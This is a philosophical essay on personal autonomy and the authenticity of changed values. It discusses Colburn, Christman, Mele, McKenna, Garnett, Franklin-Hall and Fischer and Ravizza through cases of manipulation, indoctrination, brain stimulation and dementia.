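Colburn argues that Elster never quite explains why adaptive preferences threaten autonomy when deliberate character planning does not. Elster calls the change in the fox who decides the grapes are sour "purely causal", but character planning has causes too. He also says that the fox is unaware of the change as it happens, but hunger and sleepiness also set in unnoticed, and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy. His third suggestion is that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas higher-order preferences shape planned ones. But a higher-order preference can itself be a case of sour grapes. Friedman's restless wife, for example, may want to be content at home because her society offered her no other life.

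Colburn himself proposes that the fox's change has a covert explanation, one that holds only if it stays hidden from the fox. The fox can't sincerely say he is indifferent because the grapes are sour if he knows that he thinks them sour only because he can't reach them. The student, however, can know exactly why she turned to teaching and carry on. In his 2015 chapter, Colburn defines a preference as inauthentic if its explanation is covert and authentic otherwise.

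One of his examples there is a woman who responds to sexism at work by lowering her ambitions until she sincerely no longer wants to run the company. If she says she just prefers a smaller role, she leaves out what actually changed her mind. Normally, a good outside observer's account of why someone values something includes the person's own account. When someone plays the piano because he thinks piano music is valuable, both he and the observer will mention that belief. Colburn thinks the possibility of a mismatch between the two accounts is why the history of a preference matters, and he complains that Christman's conditions don't explain why it matters. I think the complaint is fair, because it isn't obvious why a person's hypothetical non-resistance should matter so much, whereas most people can see what is troubling about someone being systematically wrong about why she cares about something.

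### When disclosure changes nothing

Colburn tests his proposal on a story about a cinema that flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. (The story is apocryphal, and the researcher behind it admitted to faking the evidence.) People leave their seats wanting ice cream and believe they want it for its merits. If someone tells them about the advertisements, Colburn expects one of three results. The desire may lapse, it may survive because they have other reasons for wanting ice cream, which then explain it in place of the advertisements, or it may persist as an unwanted craving. In a footnote he concedes that a few unusual people might keep wanting ice cream because of the advertisements, and says that their desire need not be inauthentic.

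But it is not so unusual for a value to survive disclosure, and this can happen in different ways. Suppose the video platform shows Finley that its recommender system picked jazz because jazz clips kept similar users watching longest. Finley is annoyed but goes to a jazz concert that evening anyway. By now Finley has heard a lot of jazz and can say what is good about it, so it seems right to count the value as Finley's own. The platform's choices may still be the main reason Finley started caring about jazz, even if something else keeps Finley caring about it now. Surviving disclosure is therefore better evidence about the present value than about the change that led to it.

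Elsa is a harder case. Suppose her cult tells new members that it will use drugs and relentless pressure, and teaches them that only such methods can open their ears. Elsa knows all this, believes that it is why she loves jazz, and loves jazz as much as ever. Her explanation is not covert, so her love of jazz is authentic by Colburn's 2015 definition. He could reply that her explanation still differs from the observer's, because she thinks the drugs revealed how good jazz is and the observer thinks they merely made her believe it. That would fit the motivation for his view, but the definition requires only that she can believe the facts that explain her preference and keep the preference, which she can. The case is less of a problem for Colburn's 2011 paper, which treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for independent commitments but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

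A value that doesn't survive scrutiny was not necessarily corrupt. Christman describes someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided to stay, the announcement may shake the relationship, and Christman thinks private reflection can weaken a commitment in the same way. If a value fades when its owner examines its origins, it may have depended on ignorance of them, or the examination itself may have weakened it.

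### Reflection under emotional pressure

Mirja Pérez de Calleja discusses cases of subtle indoctrination whose victims reflect on what they were taught and endorse it, and argues that autonomy needs an emotional condition as well. An invented case shows why such a condition is tempting. Ruth grows up in a close religious community. Her parents answer her questions, let her read what she likes and never punish her for doubting, but they become quietly sad whenever she drifts away and very warm when she returns. As an adult, she knows the standard objections to her faith and discusses them without mistakes. But whenever she comes close to agreeing with one, she is overcome by dread that nobody will love her, and she finds a reason to dismiss it. She knows how her parents behaved and is grateful for it.

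Ruth is not alienated from her faith, and she can know how she came by it. If her faith is not fully her own, the problem must lie in the way she reflects. Christman's examples of distorting factors include intimidation that prevents someone from considering alternatives, but nobody is intimidating Ruth, and she does consider alternatives. Her dread could itself count as a distorting factor. The emotional condition would then be a more detailed statement of a requirement Christman already has, which seems to me the most natural way to add it.

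The condition can't require people to reflect without strong feelings, because feelings are sometimes more accurate than reflection. In Christman's example from Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is in love with his cousin Sue but, because he is still married, persuades himself that he feels only a friend's concern for her. The condition also can't rule out painful feelings about giving up a value. The officer dreaded losing his friends and changed his mind anyway. Most parents would be horrified at the thought of no longer loving their children, and that horror is part of loving them.

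Unlike the officer's dread, Ruth's settles the question whatever the objection is. Unlike the parents' horror, it is about what will happen to her if she stops believing, rather than about the thing she values. A workable condition might therefore rule out cases where fear or shame about the consequences of changing one's mind decides the outcome regardless of the reasons. (Whether indoctrination is fundamentally a change in how someone responds to reasons is a separate question.) Even this condition is hard for Ruth to apply to herself, because she will remember having had a reason each time.

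One of Mele's examples, which Killmister discusses, has a clearer warning sign. Parents give a child graphic descriptions of the hell that awaits anyone who questions God's existence, and the child's belief becomes unshakeable. The fear is reasonable given what the child believes, but it also keeps the child from questioning that belief. An adult who notices that she is afraid to question a value has some reason to distrust her endorsement of it.

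### Childhood

Ordinary parents also use approval and disapproval long before their children can assess what they are learning. A four-year-old learning to share and tell the truth would do badly on Christman's original conditions, because she resists much of the teaching and any reflection she does is not minimally rational. Asking what she would have done if she could reflect properly doesn't help much, because a child who could do that would be very different from her.

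The later account does better because it relies on the adult's judgment. A woman can see that her parents praised her for owning up and scolded her for lying before she could understand why, and still be glad to be honest. But she judges her upbringing partly by standards that it gave her. Killmister raises a similar objection to Mele's own theory, which disqualifies some values that a person can't shed and that were acquired in a way that bypassed the person's capacities. Children acquire respect for reasons and evidence before they can evaluate it, and as adults they can't give it up at will, yet nobody could reflect without it. If unchosen standards counted as distorting reflection, everyone would fail Christman's test too.

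So Christman has to say which upbringings distort reflection and which merely make it possible. One of his examples of distortion is an education that severely limits opportunities to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. This rightly makes the difference depend on what the child can do later rather than on whether she agreed at the time. The honest woman can come to think that some lies are kind, while the child terrified of hell can't examine her belief at all. Ruth falls somewhere between them, and I doubt the line is sharp.

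Colburn's test also counts many values from an ordinary upbringing as authentic. Someone may know that she loves Handel because her mother played his music every Sunday, and love it no less. Colburn is more doubtful about a working-class student who says there is no point in learning for its own sake, when the real explanation for his view is his parents' lack of ambition. If the student would stop believing this once he saw where it came from, his lack of interest in university is not authentic, even if his parents never meant to cause it.

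On both accounts, values from an unchosen childhood can count as a person's own, because as an adult she can look back on that childhood with a clear understanding of it and keep the values it gave her. Values that someone else implanted in an adult overnight can equally count as her own, provided that she can still reflect clearly, learns the whole story and approves.

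## Does a change that someone else imposes fail to be yours?

Alfred Mele built his best-known cases to show that approving of your values isn't always enough, because it can matter how you got them. He has told one story several times with small variations. Sally, as he calls her in a later version, was self-centred and somewhat cruel as a teenager, but she worked hard on her character and became one of the kindest people alive. Even the thought of killing a fly disturbs her. One night, while she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people, but leaves her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, which surprises her. When she thinks about it, she finds that the desire fits everything she now values, and she decides that only weak people need morality. She kills George that afternoon.

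When Chuck was younger, he felt some guilt about torturing animals, so he deliberately did cruel things more often until the guilt went away. By the afternoon of the murder, he and Sally value the same things and approve of themselves equally. Mele holds Chuck responsible for his killings but can't see Sally as responsible for hers, and it is at least as natural to say that the cruelty is Chuck's own and not Sally's. Stories of this kind are called radical reversals. The case of Mike, the nasty little boy whom manipulators made kind overnight, suggests that the trouble isn't that Sally's new values are bad.

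### Bypassing

Mele argues that this is because the change bypassed Sally's capacities for control over her mental life, which are ordinary capacities to assess one's values, endorse and keep some of them, and revise others. Chuck used these capacities when he set about hardening himself, but the psychologists changed Sally without engaging hers. She still has them in the morning, but by then she has only Chuck's values to judge by.

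Bypassing can't be enough by itself to make a change not your own, because it probably happens to everyone. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, discusses Mele's example of Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months but feels a few resistible urges to snack every day. Suppose a manipulator uses subliminal messages to induce one such urge a day, and Carl gives in to about one in twenty of these. It would be strange to excuse him for those snacks while blaming him for the others.

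Mele therefore adds further conditions. His 1995 account, roughly, disqualifies a bypassed attitude only if the person also can't shed it and did not arrange the bypassing herself. A later condition, from his book *Manipulated Agents* (2019), is about actions. As Mele restated it in 2025, a person does not do something freely, and is not morally responsible for it, if all of the following are true:

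1. For years, until manipulators intervened, her values ruled out even a desire to do that kind of thing.
2. She was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracted her.
4. As a result, either her ability to do otherwise depends entirely on implanted values that are radically unlike her old ones, or her new values leave her unable to do otherwise in the way that Martin Luther supposedly was when he said he could do no other. (Luther's reason was working properly, but he saw so clearly what he had to do that he couldn't choose anything else.)

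The 1995 and 2019 tests can give different results for the same person. If enough of Sally's old kindness had survived for her to be able to resist killing George, the fourth condition would not hold, and she might be to blame for the murder. But her new enjoyment of cruelty would still have come from the psychologists, so on the 1995 account it might not be her own.

Mele's four conditions fit the cases he finds most powerful, but he does not offer them as a complete account of when manipulation excuses people. The second condition seems unnecessary for deciding whether a value is someone's own. A woman who was kind by temperament, and never had to work at it, would have no better claim to Chuck's values than Sally does.

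### Why Mele asks only for the absence of a bad history

Mele's conditions rule out certain histories but do not require any particular one. A stronger theory might also require people to have taken some part in forming their values for those values to be their own. Mele does not add this requirement because of an imaginary agent called Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and a robust ability to shed any of them. If Athena is possible, her values seem to be her own from the first moment, although she has never done anything. Mele isn't sure she is possible. On Donald Davidson's view, for instance, a being who came about this way would not yet have any thoughts.

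Mele's "minutelings" avoid that difficulty. Technicians keep a cloned human body unconscious for years while it matures, then give it a copy of a real person's whole psychology, including memories of things that never happened to it. The minuteling wakes up, faces a decision, and lives for at most a minute. Mele has no view about whether it is responsible for what it decides, and he does not want his theory to depend on the answer.

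Athena and the minutelings start out with values but have not changed any, so they give no reason to reject the idea that a change is a person's own only if she took part in it. A better objection is that people often change without doing much to bring it about. A man who used to live for football may notice that he hasn't thought about it in months. He could have resisted the change if it had bothered him, whereas Sally had no chance to resist hers. So it might be better to require only that the person had an opportunity to influence the change.

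### McKenna's defence of the view that history doesn't matter

Michael McKenna defends Frankfurt's denial that history matters to responsibility, though he does not fully endorse it. He imagines a god who creates Suzie Instant, a psychologically healthy thirty-year-old with deep values and false memories of growing up. The same god makes another woman from a zygote and leaves her to develop normally, and at thirty she exactly matches Suzie. McKenna argues that if the second woman acts freely, it is arbitrary to deny that Suzie does just because she came into being in an instant instead of developing over thirty years.

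He then compares Suzie with the victim in another of Mele's stories. A dean hires brainwashers to give a philosopher with many outside interests the values of a colleague who works twelve hours a day, every day. The philosopher now loves her work and, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. She could match Suzie in every present respect, so if these present facts are enough to make Suzie free and responsible, it seems they should be enough for the philosopher too.

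Mele can reply that the philosopher has a bad history and Suzie has none. McKenna asks what makes the philosopher's history bad, and the best explanation he can find is that brainwashing deprives people of the opportunity to shape their own values. The brainwashers also destroyed something she had worked for, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it would also be objectionable to brainwash a woman who had absorbed her parents' values without ever examining them. Suzie never had the opportunity to shape her own values either, so on McKenna's explanation it is hard to excuse the philosopher without excusing Suzie as well.

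McKenna also tries to explain why people are reluctant to hold the philosopher responsible. Her colleague is responsible for more than she is, because the colleague made herself so devoted to work. The dean also wronged the philosopher, and people may have good reasons to go easy on a victim even if she is blameworthy. But someone she cheated out of money might resent her even knowing about the brainwashing.

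These points make it more plausible that the philosopher is responsible for what she does now, but not that the change was hers. McKenna accepts that the philosopher's colleague formed her own values and that the dean's brainwashers forced the philosopher's values on her. One can accept this and still hold both women responsible for what they go on to do. McKenna is agnostic about whether history matters to responsibility, but he finds the idea of an opportunity to shape one's values extremely appealing.

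Björnsson, in *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, also defends a theory of blame with no separate requirement about history. On this theory, people are to blame for something if it is morally bad and results, in a normal way, from their will falling short of what morality demands. His example is Billy, a good father until manipulators implant selfish values in him overnight. The next morning, Billy sneaks out to play golf and leaves his children, aged two, four and five, home alone. Björnsson feels torn about whether Billy is to blame, and other people seem to be torn too. When Mele surveyed people about a similar case, their average agreement that the agent was responsible was a little over 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

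Björnsson thinks people are torn because they can explain what Billy did by either the manipulation or his present selfishness. Björnsson prefers the second explanation for judging blame. But Billy's selfishness can't explain how he became selfish, and neither can anything he cared about the day before. Björnsson's theory therefore allows us to assign Billy some blame for the golf trip without implying that the change in his values was his own.

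### Subjection to another person's will

Another possible explanation of these cases is that the victims are under someone else's control. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett describes social autonomy, the freedom of not being subject to a foreign will. People often get others to do things without subjecting them to a foreign will, for example by persuading them with reasons. Roughly, someone else's will is not foreign to you if you can understand what they intend to get you to do and how, and you would not reject their intention if you knew about it. Your lack of objection must not itself result from subjection to a foreign will. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit is not subject to a foreign will, even though hypnosis isn't rational persuasion.

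A person is more subject to an influencer's will the more strongly they would reject the influencer's intention, the more the influence raises the chance of the intended result, and the more specific the intention is. Garnett uses the last two factors to distinguish indoctrination from education. Teachers at an indoctrinating school want their pupils to believe a fixed set of doctrines, and make it very unlikely that the pupils will ever change their minds. Teachers at an enlightened school want their pupils to believe whatever is true, and can't reliably predict what their pupils will conclude. Children don't choose either kind of schooling, but adults who went to the enlightened school are much less subject to their old teachers' wills.

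This account also gives plausible results in the cases involving jazz. Elsa's cult wanted her to love jazz in particular and worked hard to make that happen. The company behind Finley's video platform presumably just wanted Finley to keep watching, and would have been as pleased if Finley had become obsessed with chess. So Finley is less subject to the company's will than Elsa is to the cult's, even if both Elsa and Finley would object to what happened.

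### The psychologists and the storm

Both diagnoses count against Sally's change. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) separates them with a case that has no manipulator. Natalie is as sweet as Sally used to be. One night, an electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her much as the psychologists changed Sally. She wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour.

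Nobody intended the change in Natalie's values, so she is not subject to anyone's will. If Sally's new values are not her own because the psychologists controlled her, that reason does not apply to Natalie's. On the bypassing view, the two cases are alike, because neither the psychologists nor the storm engaged the women's capacities to assess and revise their values. This seems right. Natalie's family would think that the storm had done something to her, rather than that she had changed her mind about murder.

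Some philosophers who focus on manipulators accept that Natalie is responsible for the killing. De Marco and Cyr therefore challenge them with cases that do involve manipulators. For example, Gideon Yaffe suggests that manipulators reduce their victims' freedom because they would correct any victim who strayed, which leaves the victims fewer possible lives. But if the psychologists had died as soon as they finished with Sally, nobody would have been there to correct her, and her new values would seem no more her own.

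Robyn Repko Waller's view depends instead on another agent's effective intention that the person act in a certain way. De Marco and Cyr reply with cases in which someone's values are changed by accident. The psychologists might have gone to the wrong address and changed Sally's values by mistake. In another case, a man is driving to his next target with a value-changing machine in his truck. He hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the button, and the machine changes the values of a woman asleep on a passing bus. It is hard to believe that her new values are her own just because he didn't press the button himself.

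Some of these counterexamples are stronger against accounts of responsibility for actions than against accounts of value change. In one, Sally also kills a witness, which the psychologists neither intended nor foresaw, and this is a problem for Waller's account of responsibility for the second killing. But the psychologists did intend the values that led to it, so on a manipulator-focused account of value change, those values could still count as not Sally's own. The truck case is harder to answer this way, because the driver never intended to change that woman's values.

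Xiaofei Liu argues that cases without manipulators are a problem for bypassing views too. Suppose that a machine nobody designed or controls sends out random radio signals that shape the character and thoughts of a man called Plum, who otherwise reasons like anyone else. Liu argues that if the signals bypass Plum's capacities for control, then in a deterministic universe the ordinary causes of people's characters bypass theirs too, and nobody there is responsible for anything. De Marco replies that bypassing alone isn't enough to remove responsibility, and that whether Plum is responsible depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly reverse his values, he is in Sally's position and unlike most people. If they only give him an occasional urge, he is more like Carl. A weakness of this reply is that it depends heavily on how large and sudden the change is, and many cases will fall in between.

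### Control without bypassing

In another of Mele's stories, someone exercises control without bypassing anything. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact state. She works out that if she creates a zygote with a particular constitution in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man who will bring the event about, so she creates it. The man, Ernie, grows up mentally healthy and ideally self-controlled. Thirty years later he deliberates, judges that a certain action would be best, and performs it, bringing about the event as Diana planned.

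Mele's story is about an action, but we can extend it to a change of values. Suppose Diana's plan requires Ernie to care about rivers. He is indifferent to them until a friend takes him fishing. He then starts to read about pollution, argues with local farmers, and becomes devoted to protecting the river. Diana foresaw all of this. Her plan relied on Ernie using his capacities for assessing his values, so she did not bypass them.

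Mele compares Ernie with Bernie, who lives exactly the same life but whose identical zygote formed in the normal way. Neither man had any say over his zygote, the laws of nature or the state of the world when his life began. Mele thinks that anyone who believes responsibility is compatible with determinism should hold Ernie responsible for what he does. By the same reasoning, Ernie's devotion to rivers is as much his own as Bernie's is.

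De Marco and Cyr count Ernie as a problem for bypassing views, because many people think he is less responsible than Bernie. Garnett thinks the trouble is that Ernie is as subject to a foreign will as the graduate of the indoctrinating school, because Diana's intention is specific and her influence makes the intended result certain. Human indoctrinators can't predict what open-minded people will do, so they can control people for years only by making their attitudes rigid. Diana can predict this, so she can leave Ernie open-minded. Garnett thinks her influence makes Ernie less free, but that it may still be fair to praise and blame him.

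Garnett's explanation is compatible with the change being Ernie's own. If Ernie learned about Diana, he could reasonably resent her for using him. But he could also reconsider his reasons for protecting the river, find that they were still good, and carry on. Being subject to someone else's will may be bad for him even when the values he acquires under it are his own.

### Deep brain stimulation

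Some medical treatments can change a patient's values without anyone trying to control the patient. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that stimulate particular areas of the brain. Doctors in the United Kingdom routinely use it for the movement disorders Parkinson's disease and dystonia, and researchers have considered it as an experimental treatment for anorexia nervosa.

A 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became hypersexual after this treatment. When he returned to what seemed his normal self, he faced urges he did not want and could not control. His values seem to have stayed the same, so he could use them to decide whether the treatment was worth its side effects. Apathy, which doctors have also observed after such surgery, can be worse in this respect, because someone who stops caring about what used to matter to her may not care that she has stopped.

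Suppose brain stimulation has made a patient apathetic, and she says that she is happy to continue it. Her doctors did not intend to make her apathetic, so manipulator-focused views give no reason to deny that the change is her own. The bypassing view does, provided that she is practically unable to shed her new attitude. In one sense she can shed it, because her doctors can switch off the stimulation, but she has to care enough to ask. If they paused it and she was then horrified by how little she had cared, that would be good evidence that the change was not her own.

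Anorexia is more complicated because the aim of treatment may be to change the patient's values. Suppose a woman asks for stimulation to help her care less about being thin, and it works. The electrodes bypass her capacities for assessing her values, but she arranged this herself, so on Mele's account the new outlook can be hers. On Garnett's account, her surgeon's will is not foreign to her. If the surgeon had operated against her wishes, both accounts would count against the change, even if it made her healthier. (Mele's four-part condition might not apply, because she may not have been responsible for the values that came with her illness.)

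Even then, it might be a mistake to assume her earlier values were truly hers. Some people with anorexia see the illness as alien, while others see it as part of who they are. If the illness first changed her values by bypassing her capacities, the surgeon may have removed values that were never her own. Bypassing counts separately against the illness's change and the surgeon's, but it does not determine which values she should return to.

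Some bioethicists suggest looking at how a person's values fit together over time. On their view, even a radical change can be authentic if it makes sense to her in light of other values she keeps throughout. For example, a woman with anorexia who has always wanted to be a good mother might see why she should care less about her weight. This view also allows that someone who has built a coherent set of values around anorexia over many years might hold those values authentically.

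### Dementia

Andrew Franklin-Hall discusses changes of value in dementia in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024). Mr Amato used to think privacy and propriety were essential to living with dignity. Now that he has Alzheimer's disease, he walks around his care home half undressed and doesn't seem to mind. Ms Bell, who also has dementia, used to want to keep heirlooms in the family, but now enjoys giving them to neighbours and friends. Franklin-Hall asks whether their former values still affect what is good for them.

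His answer depends on whether the person is answerable for no longer having the value. People are answerable if they can still understand and appreciate what they used to care about and why, because it then makes sense to ask them why they changed their minds. They needn't have thought about the change when it happened. Don, who once wanted to stay a bachelor all his life, is now happy with a wife and child and finds his old outlook alien. But he can still see what appealed to him about living without family responsibilities, so his present values count as a revision of his old ones. The man who drifted away from football is also answerable for the change. Mr Amato may not be, if he can no longer appreciate why privacy mattered to him. In that case, his old concern for privacy still counts towards what is good for him now.

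Manipulator-focused views give no reason to deny that Mr Amato's change was his own, since nobody was trying to change him. Mele's four-part condition doesn't cover him either, because it requires a sudden change brought about by manipulation. De Marco notes that Mele intends his view to cover cases without manipulators too, but dementia is usually gradual. The general idea of bypassing fits better, because Mr Amato, like Sally, lost a value without exercising any judgment about it. The fit is imperfect because the psychologists worked around Sally's capacities and left them intact, whereas Alzheimer's disease damages the capacities themselves.

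Answerability may also explain how Sally could come to own her new values even though the overnight change was not hers. Franklin-Hall sets manipulation aside, but he discusses someone who loses all memory of her past in an accident and is otherwise unimpaired. Although she was not responsible for the initial change in her values, she is answerable for the values she adopts from then on, because she can reconsider the sorts of reasons that supported her old ones. If Sally can still appreciate why she used to be kind, she too might be answerable for the values she adopts after the change. She would be more like Mr Amato if the psychologists had also removed her ability to appreciate kindness.

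Franklin-Hall applies his test to one value at a time. Agnieszka Jaworska would consult Ms Bell's former values only after she had lost the ability to care about anything. Franklin-Hall points out an odd result of this view. Suppose Ms Bell stops caring about the heirlooms at eighty-five and stops caring about anything at eighty-eight. On Jaworska's view, her old wish to keep them in the family would stop counting at eighty-five and start counting again three years later.

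On Franklin-Hall's view, Ms Bell's old wish can count throughout, alongside whatever she cares about now. She may not be responsible for forgetting why the heirlooms mattered, but her wish to make her neighbours happy can still be her own. Her daughter could perhaps respect both wishes by setting aside the things that used to mean most to her mother and letting her give away the rest.

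## Is a changed value yours if it still answers to reasons?

Franklin-Hall wanted to know whether Ms Bell could still appreciate why the heirlooms had once mattered to her. Some philosophers consider this sensitivity to reasons the core of self-government. On their view, someone who can't see the reasons against what she is doing, or can't act on them, isn't governing herself, however content she may be. This suggests testing a changed value by asking whether you would give it up if you came across good enough reasons to. Daniel might well listen to less jazz if he started to lose friends over it, whereas Elsa might take every such loss as a sign of her devotion.

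### Recognising reasons and acting on them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their theory is about moral responsibility for actions, which they hold doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. In *Precis of My Way* (2010), Fischer imagines driving a car to the right without knowing that the steering is faulty. If he had tried to go left, the car would have gone right anyway. But he didn't try, so the fault made no difference, and he guided the car just as he would have guided a working one.

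To decide whether someone had this kind of control, Fischer and Ravizza look at the process that actually led to the action and ask what the person would have done if the same kind of process had operated but the reasons had been different. They call the process a "mechanism", though Fischer says he only means a way of coming to act. Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism, and electrical stimulation of the brain by a hidden surgeon is another.

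Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to choose and act on the reasons one recognises. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain receptivity with the example of a woman who buys a concert ticket for $50. If the ticket had cost $5 million, she would have seen that as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But suppose she would not have seen $6 million as too much. Then she doesn't seem to understand prices, and her good sense about $5 million looks like a fluke. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require regular receptivity, which means that the reasons a person would recognise must form an understandable pattern. Some of those reasons must also be moral.

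Fischer and Ravizza ask for much less reactivity. They require only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. If they required people to act on every good reason they recognised, they would excuse the teacher who reads a novel when she thinks she ought to be preparing her class. They also claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that anyone who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any such reason.

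Mele challenged this with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and made him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would have left the house if it had been on fire, so he meets the reactivity requirement and, under the theory, is responsible for staying at home. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accepted this but said Fred need not be to blame, since responsibility only makes someone a candidate for blame. Fischer was later willing to strengthen the requirement, so that responding to a very extreme incentive might not be enough. The stronger version is better for values, because a fanatic who would abandon his cause only to save the earth from destruction isn't open to reconsidering it in any useful sense.

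### Making the mechanism your own

Fischer and Ravizza don't think that responsiveness to reasons is enough for responsibility, because brainwashers could produce it. Their example is Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon secretly gives her "pro-life" preferences and higher-order preferences that support them. She would change her mind again if she recognised a good reason to, but she doesn't. Fischer and Ravizza say that her choices may respond to reasons and still not be hers.

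They explain this by saying that Mary has not yet taken responsibility for the mechanism behind her choices. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) gives three conditions for taking responsibility. The person must see that her choices affect the world, accept that she is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude because of how she acts, and base this view of herself appropriately on her evidence. Children normally come to see themselves this way during their moral education.

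Mele's objection concerns a philosopher called Phil, who has concluded after long reflection that nobody is ever a fair target for resentment or gratitude. Phil is an otherwise ordinary, decent man who gives to charity and helps his neighbours. Since he rejects the second condition, the theory implies that he isn't responsible for these acts. Fischer and Ravizza at first compared him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where the boat goes. But Phil thinks his choices make a difference, and he makes them with care. Fischer later thought this difference might be important, and said he was willing to drop the second condition.

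In his 2025 paper, Mele also uses the case of Phil to argue against the evidence condition. Surgeons implant in Phil the belief that he is a fair target for praise and blame after all. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and feels that he deserves some credit. His new view of himself didn't come from acting and seeing the results, but few people would refuse him credit for that reason.

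Changes of value raise another difficulty for the ownership condition. Mary took responsibility for her ordinary deliberation long before the surgery, and she is still deliberating now. Fischer and Ravizza have to say that deliberating from implanted preferences is a different mechanism, one she hasn't taken responsibility for. They admit that they have no full theory of when two mechanisms are the same, and they rely on the intuition that implanted inputs make a difference. The intuition is a good one, but it implies that Mary's new view isn't hers because the surgery bypassed her judgment. Her beliefs about her own agency add little to that explanation.

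Fischer and Ravizza also allow that Mary could become responsible fairly soon afterwards, for instance by learning about the surgery and accepting her new preferences. As with Sally, that might make those preferences her own from then on without making the change hers.

### From actions to values

Fischer thinks his theory might extend to emotions and character traits. To extend it to values, we have to decide what "doing otherwise" means. Because a value lasts longer than an action, the alternative to having it could be never having acquired it or giving it up now.

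Reacting to a reason also works differently for values than for actions. Someone who thinks a ticket is too expensive can just not buy it, but someone who thinks she cares too much about her career can't stop caring by deciding to. People often stay motivated by a value after they stop believing its object is good. A woman who still feels a pang of envy a month after concluding that promotion doesn't matter can still be responsive to reasons, provided her envy would tend to fade as she continued to hold that view.

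There are then three things we might want to know about someone whose values have changed:

- Did reasons bring about the change?
- Would the person revise the new value now if they met good reasons against it?
- Is the person still sensitive to reasons in general?

The answers can differ, as they do for Mary. Reasons had nothing to do with her change, but she would revise her new view if she recognised good reasons to, and she reasons as well as she ever did. Conversely, suppose a man joins a political party at twenty because of sound arguments about wages, and by fifty he dismisses every criticism of the party without listening. His original change of values was his own, even though the way he now holds the value does him no credit. We learn least about any particular value from someone's general sensitivity to reasons, since people can do their accounts and bring up children sensibly while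 belonging to a cult. The loss of that sensitivity is more informative, because if dementia has left someone unable to follow any reason for or against what she cares about, there is little point in asking whether she would revise one of her values.

What caused the change bears most directly on whether it was the person's own, but this is hard to establish because people misremember why they changed their minds. It is usually easier to find out how they respond to objections now. Their responses are some evidence about the past, since people who came to a value by thinking about it usually know what would count against it, but Mary's case shows that this evidence can mislead.

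### The hunter and the convert

Marta has hunted deer since she was fourteen. A colleague argues that deer feel pain much as dogs do, that many of them die slowly from bad shots, and that she doesn't need the meat. She spends several weeks looking for a good reply, fails to find one, and sells her rifle. Paul, who used to hunt with her, joins a commune whose leader teaches that deer are sacred. After months of little sleep and constant praise for obedience, he gives up hunting too. Both now value leaving deer alone. The table lists four things that could happen next and how Marta and Paul would each respond.

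| Challenge | Marta | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| A biologist offers good evidence that many of the deer hunters used to shoot now starve in winter. | She checks the figures and begins to wonder whether some hunting is kinder. | He says that outsiders invent such figures to test the faithful. |
| A friend points out that pigs on some farms suffer more than wild deer do. | She agrees, feels uncomfortable, and goes on eating bacon for a year. | He says that the leader hasn't mentioned pigs. |
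| Snow cuts off the house, and shooting a deer is the only way to feed a hungry child. | She shoots the deer and is sorry about it. | He radios the leader for permission. |
| The person who persuaded them announces, without explanation, that hunting is fine after all. | She asks what changed his mind. | He goes hunting the next morning. |

When Marta eats bacon, she recognises the reason not to but doesn't act on it. Fischer and Ravizza's low requirement for reactivity allows for this kind of lapse. Paul's last response shows that being easy to change is different from being responsive to reasons. If we measured only how firmly each of them held their new value, Marta might seem more dogmatic than Paul.

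Paul's responses also form an understandable pattern, since anyone who knows what the leader has said can predict them. So regularity isn't enough. The pattern has to be one of recognising reasons, and the leader's bare word isn't much of a reason about deer. (Whether we can say this without already knowing which reasons are genuine is a question for a later section.)

Todd and Tognazzini describe a man whose blindness is even more selective. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't see this about your pain. If he recognizes reasons in a regular enough pattern, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, though he couldn't have seen what was wrong with it. Otherwise, it implies that he isn't responsible for slapping other people either, which also seems wrong.

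The same dilemma arises for Paul, who may be an excellent accountant and quick to notice the tricks of other sects. If reasoning well about other things is enough, his attitude to deer counts as his own. But if his blind spot disqualifies all his reasoning, none of his values are his own, not even an affection for his sister that long predates the commune. One repair Todd and Tognazzini suggest is to require that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present. For values, this means asking whether the person can recognise the considerations that bear on the particular value, regardless of how well they reason about other things.

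Todd and Tognazzini are sympathetic to the doubt that blindness can be so selective. If a friend sees that he shouldn't have broken his promise to Jim but claims he can't see the same about Jill, he is probably being obstinate. Perhaps Paul, who sees through other gurus, could also see through his own but refuses to. But they point out that a person could be blind to a whole type of reason. Someone whom a sect has taught to hear all criticism as temptation might be an example.

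### Indoctrination as a change in what counts as a reason

Paul may well be able to give more reasons for sparing deer than Marta can. Yaffe's (2003) account of indoctrination explains how this is possible. In *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination*, Raimondi (2021) recounts Yaffe's example of a woman whom followers of the cult leader David Koresh lure to his compound. By the end of a weekend seminar, she believes Koresh is the messiah. When he later asks her for a donation, she reflects carefully and agrees.

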